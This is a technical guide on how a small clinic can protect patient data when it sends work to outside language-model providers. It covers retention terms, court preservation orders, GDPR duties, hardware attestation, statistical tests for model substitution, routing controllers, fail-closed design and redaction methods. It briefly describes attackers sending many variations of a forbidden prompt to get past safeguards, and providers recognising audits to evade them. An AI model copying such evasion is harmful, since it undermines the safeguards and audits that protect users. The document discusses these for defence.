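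Search is another exception. When a Gemini model consults Google Search through the Developer API, Google stores the prompt, the context and the output for 30 days, and the customer cannot switch this off. On Google Cloud, Google stores the search queries and any context sent with them for up to three days, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that the company is legally required to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even for zero-retention customers.

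The terms also depend on where the customer buys access. A clinic with OpenAI's approval for zero retention has to apply again if it uses the same models through Google Cloud. The setting that switches off storage in OpenAI's API does not stop Google's 30-day logs. When a customer uses Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, Amazon processes the data on the customer's behalf, not Anthropic. The clinic therefore has to approve a specific route to a model, not just the model or its maker.

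### Longer retention for the strongest models

Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, including the most recent additions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which were added in November. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic argues that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one succeeds, and a system that deletes each request immediately cannot connect them. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. Approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

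OpenAI responded with Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August. Automated systems look for patterns across requests, which are stored either on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented this as a split between the two companies, and quoted Anthropic as expecting that its own policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business.

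The split has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a similar system, in which the monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud account and flags go to the customer's staff. Anthropic is introducing it in phases from autumn 2026 and lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention in the meantime. OpenAI now reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice. It may then keep encrypted logs that humans can review only if the law requires it. To investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may keep flagged content that its staff may read.

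Both systems change who holds the stored copy, but the clinic must still trust the provider not to make another while the model processes the prompt. A small clinic may also lack the staff to run its own encrypted storage and investigate alerts. For the appeal, the clinic could instead use a less capable model that Anthropic still offers with ordinary zero retention.

### How a court overrode a deletion promise

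The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI asked the court to reconsider or narrow the order, and the court refused within days.

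OpenAI normally deleted user content after 30 days. According to The Decoder, the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. None of them were parties to the lawsuit or had done anything to lose the protection OpenAI had promised.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the data it had to keep excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and that OpenAI also had to keep preserving the output of certain agreed accounts. A 22 October update to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York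 Times’ data demands* (2025) says the newspaper was still demanding a set of user data from April to September.

In the same dispute, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order in January 2026 that OpenAI give the news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The order covered consumer conversations, not API requests, but it shows that a stored log can reach a third party the user never dealt with.

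The order did not cover zero-retention customers, for whom OpenAI had no ordinary logs to preserve. The clinic should therefore prefer a provider that never stores the request to one that promises to delete it later. But a future court might not exempt such customers, so the safest protection against a preservation order is to leave private details out of the request.

### Other companies in the chain and the duties of a processor

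A provider usually relies on other companies. OpenAI's July 2026 list of them includes Cloudflare, which delivers network traffic, and Microsoft, which may process data in many countries. For requests to OpenAI's American and European addresses, Cloudflare ends the TLS encryption within the chosen region, so the clinic's text is readable on Cloudflare's equipment before it reaches the model. A European clinic can use the European address only after OpenAI has approved the clinic for one of the special retention arrangements, and it pays 10% more for newer models.

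In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turns some of these concerns into legal duties. It distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. The clinic is normally the controller and the provider its processor. Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of proper protection, so the clinic has to investigate a provider before it admits it. The two must also have a binding contract under which the processor has to:

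- process the data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise;
- bind its staff to confidentiality and secure the data;
- obtain the controller's authorisation for sub-processors and impose the same duties on them;
- help the controller to answer requests from the people whom the data concerns and to deal with security breaches;
- delete or return the data when the service ends, unless EU or national law requires storage;
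- give the controller the information it needs to verify compliance, and allow audits.

The original processor stays fully liable to the controller if a sub-processor fails in its duties. If a processor chooses its own purpose for the data, such as training its own product on patient records, the law treats it as a controller for that use. Health data needs a further justification under Article 9 of the GDPR, and a clinic that handles it on a large scale may have to assess the risks in writing first. The GDPR also limits processing to the data that the purpose requires, so a signed contract alone doesn't justify sending the data.

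Standard contracts meet these duties in the way that suits the provider. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer gives a general authorisation for the listed sub-processors, and OpenAI notifies it of changes. The customer may inspect OpenAI at most once a year, and where the law permits, OpenAI may supply a summary of audit reports instead. A small clinic will rarely do more than read that summary, but when a notice names a new company, it can suspend the provider until someone has looked at that company.

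### How attestation works

Attestation offers something that contracts and audits do not, a check that the clinic's own computer can perform before it sends anything. It relies on a protected area of a processor, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, which the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read or modify. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, who use attestation to secure a gateway, explain the mechanism. In outline, it has four steps:

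1. **Measurement.** When the machine loads a program into the enclave, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash *m* of the exact program image. Even a tiny change to the image produces a different hash.
2. **Signed report.** The coordinator sends a fresh random number *n*. The hardware returns a report containing *m* and *n*, signed with a key whose certificate traces back to the hardware's maker.
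3. **Key binding.** The program in the enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and places the public key *pk*, or a hash of it, in the same report. The private key never leaves the enclave.
4. **Verification.** The coordinator checks the signature, compares *m* with the value it expects, confirms that *n* is the number it sent, and makes sure that its connection uses *pk*. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

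With *H* for the hash function, the report can be written as:

Report = Sign(*m*, *n*, *H*(*pk*))

Including *n* stops the operator from replaying an old report from when the machine ran trustworthy software, and including *pk* stops the operator from showing a genuine report from one machine while the coordinator's connection ends at another.

A valid report proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. The hardware would also sign the measurement of a program that copies every prompt to the operator's disk. The expected value of *m* is therefore useful only if someone trustworthy has examined the source code and confirmed that compiling it yields that value. The clinic also has to trust the software on its own computer that performs the checks.

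The hardware can also leak. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their guarantees. A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as its timing or memory use, that an attacker can use to infer secrets. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a data centre's operator has. Attestation therefore protects strongly against a curious administrator or a remote intruder, but less well against an operator willing to tamper with its own machines.

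### Where attested models are available

In 2025, Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind Minions, released an encrypted version of the protocol that runs the cloud model on an Nvidia H100 graphics card in confidential computing mode. The local program verifies the attestation, agrees on keys with the enclave and encrypts every message so that only the enclave can decrypt it. An H100 also needs an enclave on the server's main processor, because that processor prepares the data for the card. The processor and the card exchange the data in encrypted form, and a careful client checks an attestation report from each. The group found that the protection slowed large models only slightly on long prompts.

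The cloud server's operator could then no longer read the extracts that the clinic's local model returns, but could still see the length and timing of the messages. The enclave has to contain the model's weights, so the researchers used models with published weights. The accuracy that Narayan and colleagues measured with GPT-4o does not apply to these models.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute also lets outside researchers inspect the software its servers run. Apple publishes the software images and records the measurement of each release in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. An Apple device encrypts its request only to servers whose software measurement appears in the log. Apple therefore can't quietly send one customer's requests to a special version of the software, because the device would refuse any version missing from the log and researchers could inspect any version in it.

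Google announced its counterpart, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, and a phone verifies the servers before sending them data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the system for Google and found, among other weaknesses, a timing side channel in the component that hides users' network addresses. Google considered the risk low. NCC Group also concluded that the design limits exposure unless Google as a whole organisation decides to break it. Users still have to trust Google to that extent, because it designs the chips, writes the software and signs the reports used to verify the servers.

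Apple and Google designed these services for their own phones and computers, not for a coordinator on an office server. The 2026 API terms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer contracts, storage choices and customer-held keys, but no attestation that a customer can verify before sending a prompt. A clinic that uses GPT, Claude or Gemini through these APIs relies on promises, legal duties and audits. It can get attestation by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a rented server with suitable graphics cards, or by using a company that runs such a service. DeepSeek v4 Flash is one candidate. If the clinic can afford a machine to run the same model in its own office, it doesn't need attestation.

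### Testing which model answers

A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantising the advertised one (storing its weights with less precision). A gateway has the same incentive. Asking the model for its name proves little, because a hidden instruction can dictate the answer, and some models misidentify themselves even when no one is being deceptive.

A better approach is to compare many answers, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same prompt can produce different replies. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, treats this comparison as a statistical two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model with the same settings, then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from one distribution.

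They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let *x* and *x′* be independent replies from the API, *y* and *y′* independent replies from the trusted copy, and *k* a score for the similarity of two replies. Then:

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

E stands for the average over many replies. If the models are the same, replies from different sources resemble each other as much as replies from one source do, and the result is zero. With a suitable similarity score, any difference between the distributions makes the result positive. The score that worked well simply counts the positions at which two replies agree. A small sample gives a non-zero value by chance, so the tester can shuffle the labels "API" and "trusted copy" many times and recompute the value each time. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester reports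 a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes, including quantisation, watermarking and further training. For 25 prompts, that is 250 short replies, which cost very little, but a single run would still miss more than a fifth of typical changes. When Gao and colleagues tested commercial services for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 differed from the weights that Meta had published. A different setting or a software error can also change the distribution of replies, so this result does not show that 11 companies cheated.

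The test needs a trusted copy of the model, and nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can run their closed models independently. The clinic could compare a gateway's replies with those from the provider's own API, which would reveal a substitution by the gateway but not by the provider. It could also repeat the test over time to detect changes. For this it should request a dated version where one exists, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, because a provider may legitimately update the model behind a general name. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce between two and three false alarms a year on average, so the clinic should repeat a positive test before it accuses anyone.

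Partial substitution is much harder to detect than full substitution. If a gateway sends a random fraction *q* of requests to a cheaper model, the MMD² is only *q*² times its value under full substitution, and the number of replies needed grows roughly as 1/*q*². For example, suppose the genuine model answers a certain question with "yes" 60% of the time and the substitute 40%. To detect full substitution with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the clinic needs about 97 answers from each source. If the gateway substitutes only one request in ten, its rate of "yes" answers is 58% instead of 60%, and the clinic needs about 9,500 answers from each source.

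A dishonest provider could also recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Will Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests based only on text are weak against quantisation, random substitution and providers that adapt to them. Token probabilities carry more information, but many APIs do not return them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less conspicuous test. It sends each prompt to the API only once, then ranks the reply among many that a trusted copy of the model has generated for the same prompt. If the models match, the ranks spread evenly over the whole range. Because no prompt is repeated, the queries can look like ordinary traffic, but the method still needs a copy of the model.

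Attestation can show the coordinator more directly which model weights are in use, as far as the hardware can be trusted, if the measured program also checks a hash of the weights before loading them. For a closed model behind an ordinary API, the clinic can include invented appeals, for which it knows the correct answers, among its normal requests. These would reveal a substitute that performs worse on the clinic's kind of work, which is the substitution most likely to harm a patient's case.

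## Choosing which outside model gets each task

For each subtask, the coordinator has to decide whether to use one of the clinic's approved providers, and which one. The decision depends on how likely each model is to do the subtask correctly, how much it costs, how long it takes and how sensitive the request is. Research on routing has dealt mostly with correctness and cost.

### A rule for one subtask

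A simple rule compares the expected gain from outside help with its costs. Let p_local be the probability that the local model does the subtask correctly, p_outside the same probability for an outside model, and V the value of a correct result. The coordinator delegates if:

(p_outside − p_local) × V > fee + disclosure price

The disclosure price is the amount that the clinic sets on letting this provider see this request. Suppose that the subtask is to draft the appeal letter, and that a correct draft is worth $20 in staff time. The local model succeeds with probability 0.70 and the outside model with probability 0.95, for a fee of $0.50. The clinic prices disclosure at $2 for a rewritten request that omits identifying details and at $8 for the raw file. All of these numbers are assumed. The expected gain from delegating is 0.25 × $20, or $5:

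| Option | Expected gain | Fee | Disclosure price | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay local | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Send the rewritten request | $5.00 | $0.50 | $2.00 | +$2.50 |
| Send the raw file | $5.00 | $0.50 | $8.00 | −$3.50 |

Only the rewritten request is worth sending, assuming the outside model does equally well with less information. If rewriting lowered the model's success rate below 0.825, the coordinator should keep the subtask.

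When several models are approved, the coordinator chooses the one with the highest net value. A cheaper model that succeeds 90% of the time for $0.05 would have a net value of $1.95, which is less than the stronger model's, so the clinic should pay for the stronger one. Any extra delay also counts as a cost. If a member of staff earning $30 an hour had to wait six minutes longer for the outside model, the wait would cost $3 and cancel the gain.

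The probabilities are the hardest inputs to obtain. The clinic can estimate them by running each model on invented appeals with known answers, but small tests are imprecise. With 20 appeals per model, the standard error of the difference between 0.70 and 0.95 is about 11 points. The rewritten request is worthwhile only if the real difference is above 12.5 points, so a test of that size leaves considerable doubt about whether to use it. With 100 appeals per model, the standard error falls to about five points.

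The privacy loss from sending information to a provider also changes during a job, because it depends on what is already in the provider's transcript. Sending the same diagnosis twice adds little, but a new identifying detail can add a lot.

### Disclosures that should have no price

One objection is that the rule allows any disclosure if the stakes are high enough. Suppose the raw file would raise the chance of success from 0.95 with the rewritten request to 0.98. The file costs $6 more in disclosure and adds 0.03 × V in expected value, so the rule selects it whenever V exceeds $200. A lost appeal can cost a patient far more than that. The clinic would then send the entire file to gain three percentage points, including pages about relatives and old illnesses that are irrelevant to the claim. The clinic also sets the price of disclosure, even though the patient bears most of the harm.

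The clinic could set a higher price, but an overestimate of V or of p_outside could still outweigh it. The alternative is a hard rule that the coordinator applies before it compares any values:

1. List every combination of provider and version of the request.
2. Remove the combinations that the clinic bars. For example, no provider may receive the raw file or the patient's name, and a provider without the required health-data contract may receive nothing about a patient.
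3. Calculate the net value of each remaining combination.
4. Choose the highest if it is positive. Otherwise, keep the subtask local.

*Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (Langiu, 2026) is similarly strict, counting any sensitive item in an outgoing message as a critical breach, whether or not the provider keeps or uses it.

Hard rules can also do harm. A ban on sending any diagnosis would rule out outside help with most appeals, and some patients might lose treatment because of a weaker letter. The bans should therefore be few and specific, and sending anything else should carry a penalty that the coordinator weighs against the benefit. A short list is also easier for a simple program to enforce.

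### Cascades and difficulty predictors

Early routing systems were designed to reduce fees. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and a checker scores the answer. If the score is too low, the question goes to a more expensive model. FrugalGPT, a 2023 system, learned which models to put in the cascade for a given budget. A difficulty predictor instead chooses a model before any has answered. Hybrid LLM, from 2024, used a small router to estimate from the question alone whether a small model would do about as well as a large one.

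These methods disclose different amounts of data. If a cascade starts with the local model, only the subtasks that fail the check leave the computer. With a local success rate of 0.70 and a perfect checker, that would be 30 subtasks in 100. A real checker will pass some wrong answers and reject some right ones, sending those subtasks out unnecessarily. A cascade through several outside companies is worse for privacy because every company whose model tries the request receives it. A difficulty predictor on the clinic's computer sends each request to at most one provider, but it sends some that the local model could have answered.

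A poor router can do worse than using a single strong model for every question. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a router called Prompt-to-Leaderboard in *SciOrch*. It predicts from a question which model people would prefer. On 240 difficult science questions with figures, the models it chose answered 42.1% correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro alone answered 52.9% correctly. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the router, which could read only the text extracted from the figures.

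The same research shows why routing is still attractive. On one of the two benchmarks, the best model answered about 42% of the questions correctly, but at least one of three models was right on 74%, so a perfect router would answer far more questions correctly than the best single model. Guo and colleagues argue that a router that chooses one model at the start misses much of this gain, because one model may be better at reading a graph and another at the calculation that follows.

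### Controllers trained to split and route

By 2026, researchers were training language models to divide a task and choose a model for each part. Cui, Xie and colleagues (*Uno-Orchestra*, 2026) and Guo and colleagues each trained a small controller to direct commercial models. Sakana AI sells a similar system as a service and describes it in the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026).

| | Uno-Orchestra | SciOrch | Fugu-Ultra |
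|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 7-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model | Sakana AI's own trained model |
| Where it runs | Can run on the user's computer | Can run on the user's computer | Sakana AI's service |
| Chooses between | 9 commercial models | 16 commercial models | A pool that includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Training reward | Correctness and cost | Correctness | Correctness and a valid plan |
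| Disclosure in the reward | No | No | No |
| Accuracy | 77.0% | 55.2% (mean of five runs) | 74.4% (average of 11 benchmarks) |
| Best single model | Claude Opus, 74.3% | Gemini 3 Pro, 52.9% | GPT-5.5, 70.5% |
| Cost | $0.10 per query | $10.42 for 240 questions | $5 per million input tokens, $30 per million output tokens at launch |
| Cost of best single model | $5.58 per query | $5.97 for 240 questions | No comparison in the technical report |

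The three systems' accuracies come from different tests, so each can be compared only with that of the single model in the same column. The Fugu-Ultra averages are simple means of Sakana AI's published scores.

**Uno-Orchestra.** The controller either answers a task itself or writes a plan of subtasks. For each subtask, it names a model and a type of action, such as reading a document or running code. Cui and colleagues first trained it to imitate 61,201 examples in which a stronger controller had reached the right answer. It then practised on 2,976 questions that the stronger controller had failed. The reward for each attempt simplifies to:

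R = b × (1 − 0.1 × c) + (1 − b) × s

Here b is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the cost scaled from 0 to 1, and s is a reward of at most 0.1 for a properly formed plan. The cheapest correct answer earns 1, the most expensive correct answer earns 0.9, and a wrong answer earns at most 0.1. The controller gets no reward for withholding text from a provider.

Its accuracy was well above that of older methods such as AutoMix, a 2023 cascade that averaged about 40% on the same benchmarks at $0.30 per query. The lead over Claude Opus is less certain, because the Opus figure comes from an appendix and apparently includes an additional benchmark. Another appendix table lists 75.5% for Uno-Orchestra's controller, so the real lead may be closer to one point than to three. The saving is also hard to generalise, since Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated a cost for Claude Opus 4.6 about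 600 times lower than the $5.58 here, although for different tasks.

During the second stage of training, Cui and colleagues hid the models' names behind labels that changed from task to task. When they showed the names to an earlier version of the controller, accuracy rose by less than one point in each subject area, but the cost per query rose from $0.16 to $0.82. The controller had apparently learned to favour famous, expensive models. Hiding the names saves money, but a controller trained this way can't learn that one provider keeps requests for longer than another. The clinic would have to enforce rules based on such differences outside the controller.

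At each step, the **SciOrch** controller either sends a sub-question to one model or submits a final answer. Guo and colleagues could not afford a full set of API calls for every training attempt, so they used a tree search, in which many attempts share the same first steps and then branch. The reward for an action is the average success rate of the branch it leads to, minus the average over all the options at that point. For example, if attempts that asked Gemini about a graph succeeded 75% of the time and the average over all the options was 50%, asking Gemini would earn 0.25. They also tried a penalty for API costs, but it produced no meaningful savings.

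SciOrch's best-known result, 56.7%, comes from a single run in which it answered nine more of the 240 questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro did. Its five-run mean is about 2.3 points above Gemini's score, while a single score on this test has a standard error of about three points. In the paper's own results, SciOrch cost 75% more than the best single model, although the paper concludes that it beats that model at a lower cost. It was cheaper than asking a commercial model several times and taking a majority vote. The test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, so the results are weak evidence of how the controller would do with insurance appeals.

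**Sakana Fugu.** Sakana AI trained two main versions. Fugu chooses one model for each input. It doesn't write any text to do this. A small added component reads the controller's internal state and gives each model in the pool a score. To train it, Sakana AI ran every model several times on the same questions and turned the average success rates into target probabilities:

P(j) = exp(r_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(r_k / τ)

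In this formula, r_j is the success rate of model j, and τ controls how strongly the targets favour the best model. With success rates of 90%, 80% and 30% and an assumed τ of 0.1, the targets are about 73%, 27% and 0.2%. The controller therefore learns to give the first two models substantial probability. In a second stage, Sakana AI repeatedly made small random changes to the controller and combined the versions that completed the most multi-step tasks.

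Fugu-Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps and decides which earlier results each model may see. In training, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer from a valid plan 0.5, and an unreadable plan nothing. Fugu-Ultra scored higher than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on seven of 11 benchmarks, tied for the best score on one and trailed the best of them on three. Its largest lead in software engineering was 4.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it led by only 0.2 points. Sakana AI mostly used the scores the other companies had published for their own models.

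*fugu blends models task by task* reports that, at launch, Sakana AI charged for Fugu at the rate of the most expensive model involved and the service was unavailable in Europe. From 5 January 2027, Sakana AI will charge fixed rates, starting at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The newer Fugu Ultra v2.0 still can't use some of the strongest models. Sakana AI lists Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as outside Fugu Ultra's pool.

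For privacy, the main difference is where the controller runs. The clinic could run a controller the size of Uno-Orchestra's or SciOrch's on an office computer, so only the sub-questions would leave the building. With Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, the entire request goes to the company before the controller chooses a model. Customers can exclude particular models for privacy or compliance reasons, which limits who else receives the request but doesn't keep it from Sakana AI.

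None of these systems learned to limit disclosure, so running the controller locally does not stop it from sending private details to outside models. Fuller requests often get better answers, as with MinionS, so a controller trained for accuracy may learn to send more. Researchers could subtract a disclosure penalty from the reward, as Cui and colleagues subtract cost. To calculate the penalty, they would need training tasks with private details marked, and public benchmark questions usually contain no private details. Until someone trains such a controller, the clinic can let its controller propose a model and a message, then have a separate program apply the hard rule before anything is sent.

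### Routing by sensitivity

Langiu's Privacy Guard puts sensitivity first. A local model reads the whole conversation, shortens the request, splits it into subtasks and estimates the risk that remains in each. The risk determines which of four tiers may receive the subtask:

| Tier | Type of service | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Free or untrusted services | Nothing sensitive left |
| 1 | Standard commercial APIs | Low risk |
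| 2 | Models hosted in an approved region, such as the EU | Higher risk, where regional law must apply |
| 3 | The organisation's own hardware or a dedicated server | Highest risk |

Perplexity's orchestrator is meant to make a similar but simpler choice between the device and the cloud.

Langiu measured the savings from keeping some subtasks local, but did not test whether the system assigns requests to the right tier. In 118 tests with long server logs, a local model found the cause of a fault and translated it, and a cloud model only wrote an email. The estimated cloud bill fell from $6.71 to $0.16. The clinic's arrangement is similar, with extraction on the office computer and drafting outside.

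He also tested how well local models removed planted secrets, which gives some idea of how often a sensitivity check would miss them. A seven-billion-parameter model missed 420 of 3,250 secrets, or 12.9%. All 420 were passwords, network addresses and similar company secrets in long, messy logs. The model removed every personal detail, such as medical data, but this is weak reassurance for the clinic because, in an earlier test with 40 prompts, a version of the same model running on different software leaked at least one secret every time.

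Larger models were not consistently better. A 30-billion-parameter model let through 117 of 215 secrets from the most difficult logs, while a 70-billion-parameter model let through three of 250. Even at the 70-billion-parameter model's 1.2% rate, a medical file with 50 sensitive details would leak at least one about 45% of the time, if the misses were independent. Langiu recommends running a fixed pattern-matching filter before the language model. Such a filter can reliably catch an insurance number, but not a description of a rare illness.

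A router can also classify a request correctly but too late to protect private data. If a hosted service or a rented gateway does the routing, the data has already left the clinic's computer when the router classifies the request. The coordinator has to classify the request on the clinic's computer, before it opens a connection.

The conversation history can cause the same problem even when the coordinator labels the new question correctly. It may label a question about insurance rules as harmless, then attach the earlier messages, which include the diagnosis. Systems that change models during a job can also send one company details that the user meant for another. Fugu switched between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 within a single programming task, and Fugu-Ultra shows each model the record of earlier rounds. The coordinator should start each message empty and classify the complete message,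 including any history and attachments.

### Failing closed

A fallback can undo a correct decision to keep a subtask local. Programmers often set a time limit on a model call and name a second model to use if the first doesn't answer in time. This is sensible for a public website, but dangerous when the first model is local and the second is in the cloud. A small desktop computer such as the Mac Mini needs more than five minutes to read the clinic's file. With a 60-second limit, the local model would always time out, and the fallback would send the raw file to a provider.

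To fail closed is to stop, or stay local, when a check or component fails. For the clinic, this means at least the following:

- If the sensitivity check crashes, times out or gives an unclear answer, the coordinator treats the request as private.
- If the local model fails on a private subtask, the coordinator tries again locally, uses a smaller local model or asks a member of staff.
- If an outside model is unavailable, the coordinator may try another only if the hard rule allows that provider to receive the same message.
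- If the list of approved providers is missing or unreadable, nothing leaves the computer.

The second point also applies when the local model gives a poor answer. A cascade would normally send the subtask to a stronger model, so the coordinator has to apply the hard rule again before each escalation.

Written instructions to the coordinator can't guarantee this behaviour, because the coordinator is a language model and can make mistakes. A safer design runs private subtasks in a process that has no API keys or internet access. A software error in that process can stop the work but can't send the file to a provider. The clinic can test the design by switching off the local model, submitting an invented file and watching for outgoing traffic.

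Failing closed makes the system less available. The clinic must still meet an insurer's deadline when its computer crashes, and a hurried employee might paste the file into a public chatbot, which would be worse than a controlled request to an approved provider. So the clinic needs a permitted way to finish the work. It could keep a second computer with the same local model, or have a named staff member read and approve each rewritten request. That person should not be able to override the ban on sending the raw file.

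## Rewriting a request so that it discloses less

Once the coordinator has chosen an outside model, it can still change the request before sending it. It can replace identifiers with labels, swap details for placeholders that only the clinic's computer can reverse, have a local model write a new request, or add random noise. This invented request shows how the methods differ:

> Draft an appeal for Maria Keller, 46, policy HX-20931. On 3 March, Northfield refused to pay for her etanercept. She has rheumatoid arthritis, and methotrexate damaged her liver. She is getting divorced and can't pay for it herself.

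Etanercept and methotrexate are arthritis drugs, and Northfield is an invented insurer. The appeal's argument depends on the diagnosis, the refused drug and the liver damage from methotrexate. An outside model can write the appeal without the date or the patient's name, age or policy number, all of which the clinic can add afterwards. The request can also omit the divorce, which is irrelevant to the appeal.

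A rewriter can send sensitive details that the task does not need, such as the divorce (over-disclosure), or delete details that the task does need, such as the liver damage (over-removal). A useful test has to measure both, because a rewriter could avoid over-disclosure by sending an empty message, or over-removal by copying the request exactly. The rewritten requests below are illustrations based on the published descriptions of each method, not actual outputs.

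### Removing identifiers by type

Microsoft's *Presidio* is open-source software that finds personal details in text and replaces them. It uses fixed patterns for items such as email addresses, and named entity recognition, a technique that labels names, places and dates in ordinary sentences. It might change the clinic's request to:

> Draft an appeal for PERSON, 46, policy HX-20931. On DATE, Northfield refused to pay for her etanercept. She has rheumatoid arthritis, and methotrexate damaged her liver. She is getting divorced and can't pay for it herself.

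The policy number remains in the request because no standard pattern matches this insurer's format, although the clinic could add one. The mention of the divorce also remains, because it is not an identifier. Adding a pattern to remove it would not be a proper fix, because a letter about taking a husband off a family policy would need to include that fact.

*PAAC* tested several filters on 1,000 texts with marked personal details. One of them, Presidio, removed every email address but missed 60% to 68% of passwords and other credentials, depending on the language model it used, and about half or more of the postal addresses. Its overall leak rate was 33% to 35%. A similar tool, spaCy, had a leak rate of 21% with the best model and extra rules written for the study.

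They also asked three leading models to write pattern rules, and the combined rules leaked 13.3%. GPT-5's rules caught most names by hiding runs of capitalised words, but 80% of the phrases they hid as names were something else. In a medical file, such a rule could hide the names of drugs and tests. Microsoft warns that Presidio may miss sensitive information and advises users to add other protections.

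### Placeholders that the device can reverse

PAAC replaces each sensitive detail with a placeholder that describes its role, and the device puts the real value back later. The procedure has four steps:

1. The user lists what counts as sensitive in a plain checklist and can add categories of their own.
2. A local model proposes a placeholder for each sensitive detail it finds.
3. A program checks that restoring the details reproduces the original text exactly. If not, it keeps only the replacements whose original values it can find in the text.
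4. The program stores the accepted pairs in a table on the device, and makes all replacements and restorations itself.

Suppose that the clinic's checklist covers names, ages, insurers, policy numbers, dates and family circumstances. The request becomes:

> Draft an appeal for NAME-1, AGE-1, policy POLICY-NUMBER-1. On DATE-1, INSURER-1 refused to pay for her etanercept. She has rheumatoid arthritis, and methotrexate damaged her liver. She is MARITAL-STATUS-1 and can't pay for it herself.

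In this design, the language model recognises sensitive details, which requires judgement, and an ordinary program copies the text, which requires precision. The program never deletes an entry from the table, so a name that it hides in one message stays hidden in later ones even if the model overlooks it there. If the same value has two roles, however, both may get the same placeholder. A patient aged 50 who takes 50 mg of a drug might appear to take "AGE-1 mg". That would confuse the outside model but not disclose the number.

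The placeholders themselves disclose some information. For example, the provider can infer from MARITAL-STATUS-1 that the patient's marital status is somehow relevant. *PAAC* treats such labels as necessary for the outside model's reasoning and does not count them as leaks.

The researchers tested PAAC with a four-billion-parameter local model and Gemini 3 Flash as the outside model. On 115 customer-service tasks for a shop, 5.6% of the private details reached the outside model when the checklist covered standard identifiers such as names, emails and dates, and 16.2% did when it also covered less regular categories such as products. A pattern-based filter leaked 21.8% and 51.5% at the same two levels. Hiding more details lowered PAAC's success rate, from 89.8% with no protection to 69.3% at the first level and 58.5% at the second.

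On general-knowledge questions, however, where the checklist covered ordinary nouns and names, PAAC leaked 42.0% of the details, compared with only 6.3% for the pattern-based filter.

Placeholders work when the outside model needs to know the role of a detail but not the detail itself. A model can plan to subtract RENT-1 from BALANCE-1 without seeing either figure, and the device can then calculate the result. But if the clinic had also hidden the diagnosis and the drugs, the outside model could not have explained why this patient needed etanercept. *PAAC* gives the similar example of a travel plan, which a model cannot write from its own knowledge if the name of the city is hidden.

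### Free rewriting by a local model

A local model can instead write a new request in its own words. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, built a system in which a local model does this, an outside model answers the new request, and the local model combines that answer with the original request. The clinic's request might become:

> Write a formal appeal to a health insurer that has refused to pay for a patient's medication. Explain that an earlier treatment caused side effects.

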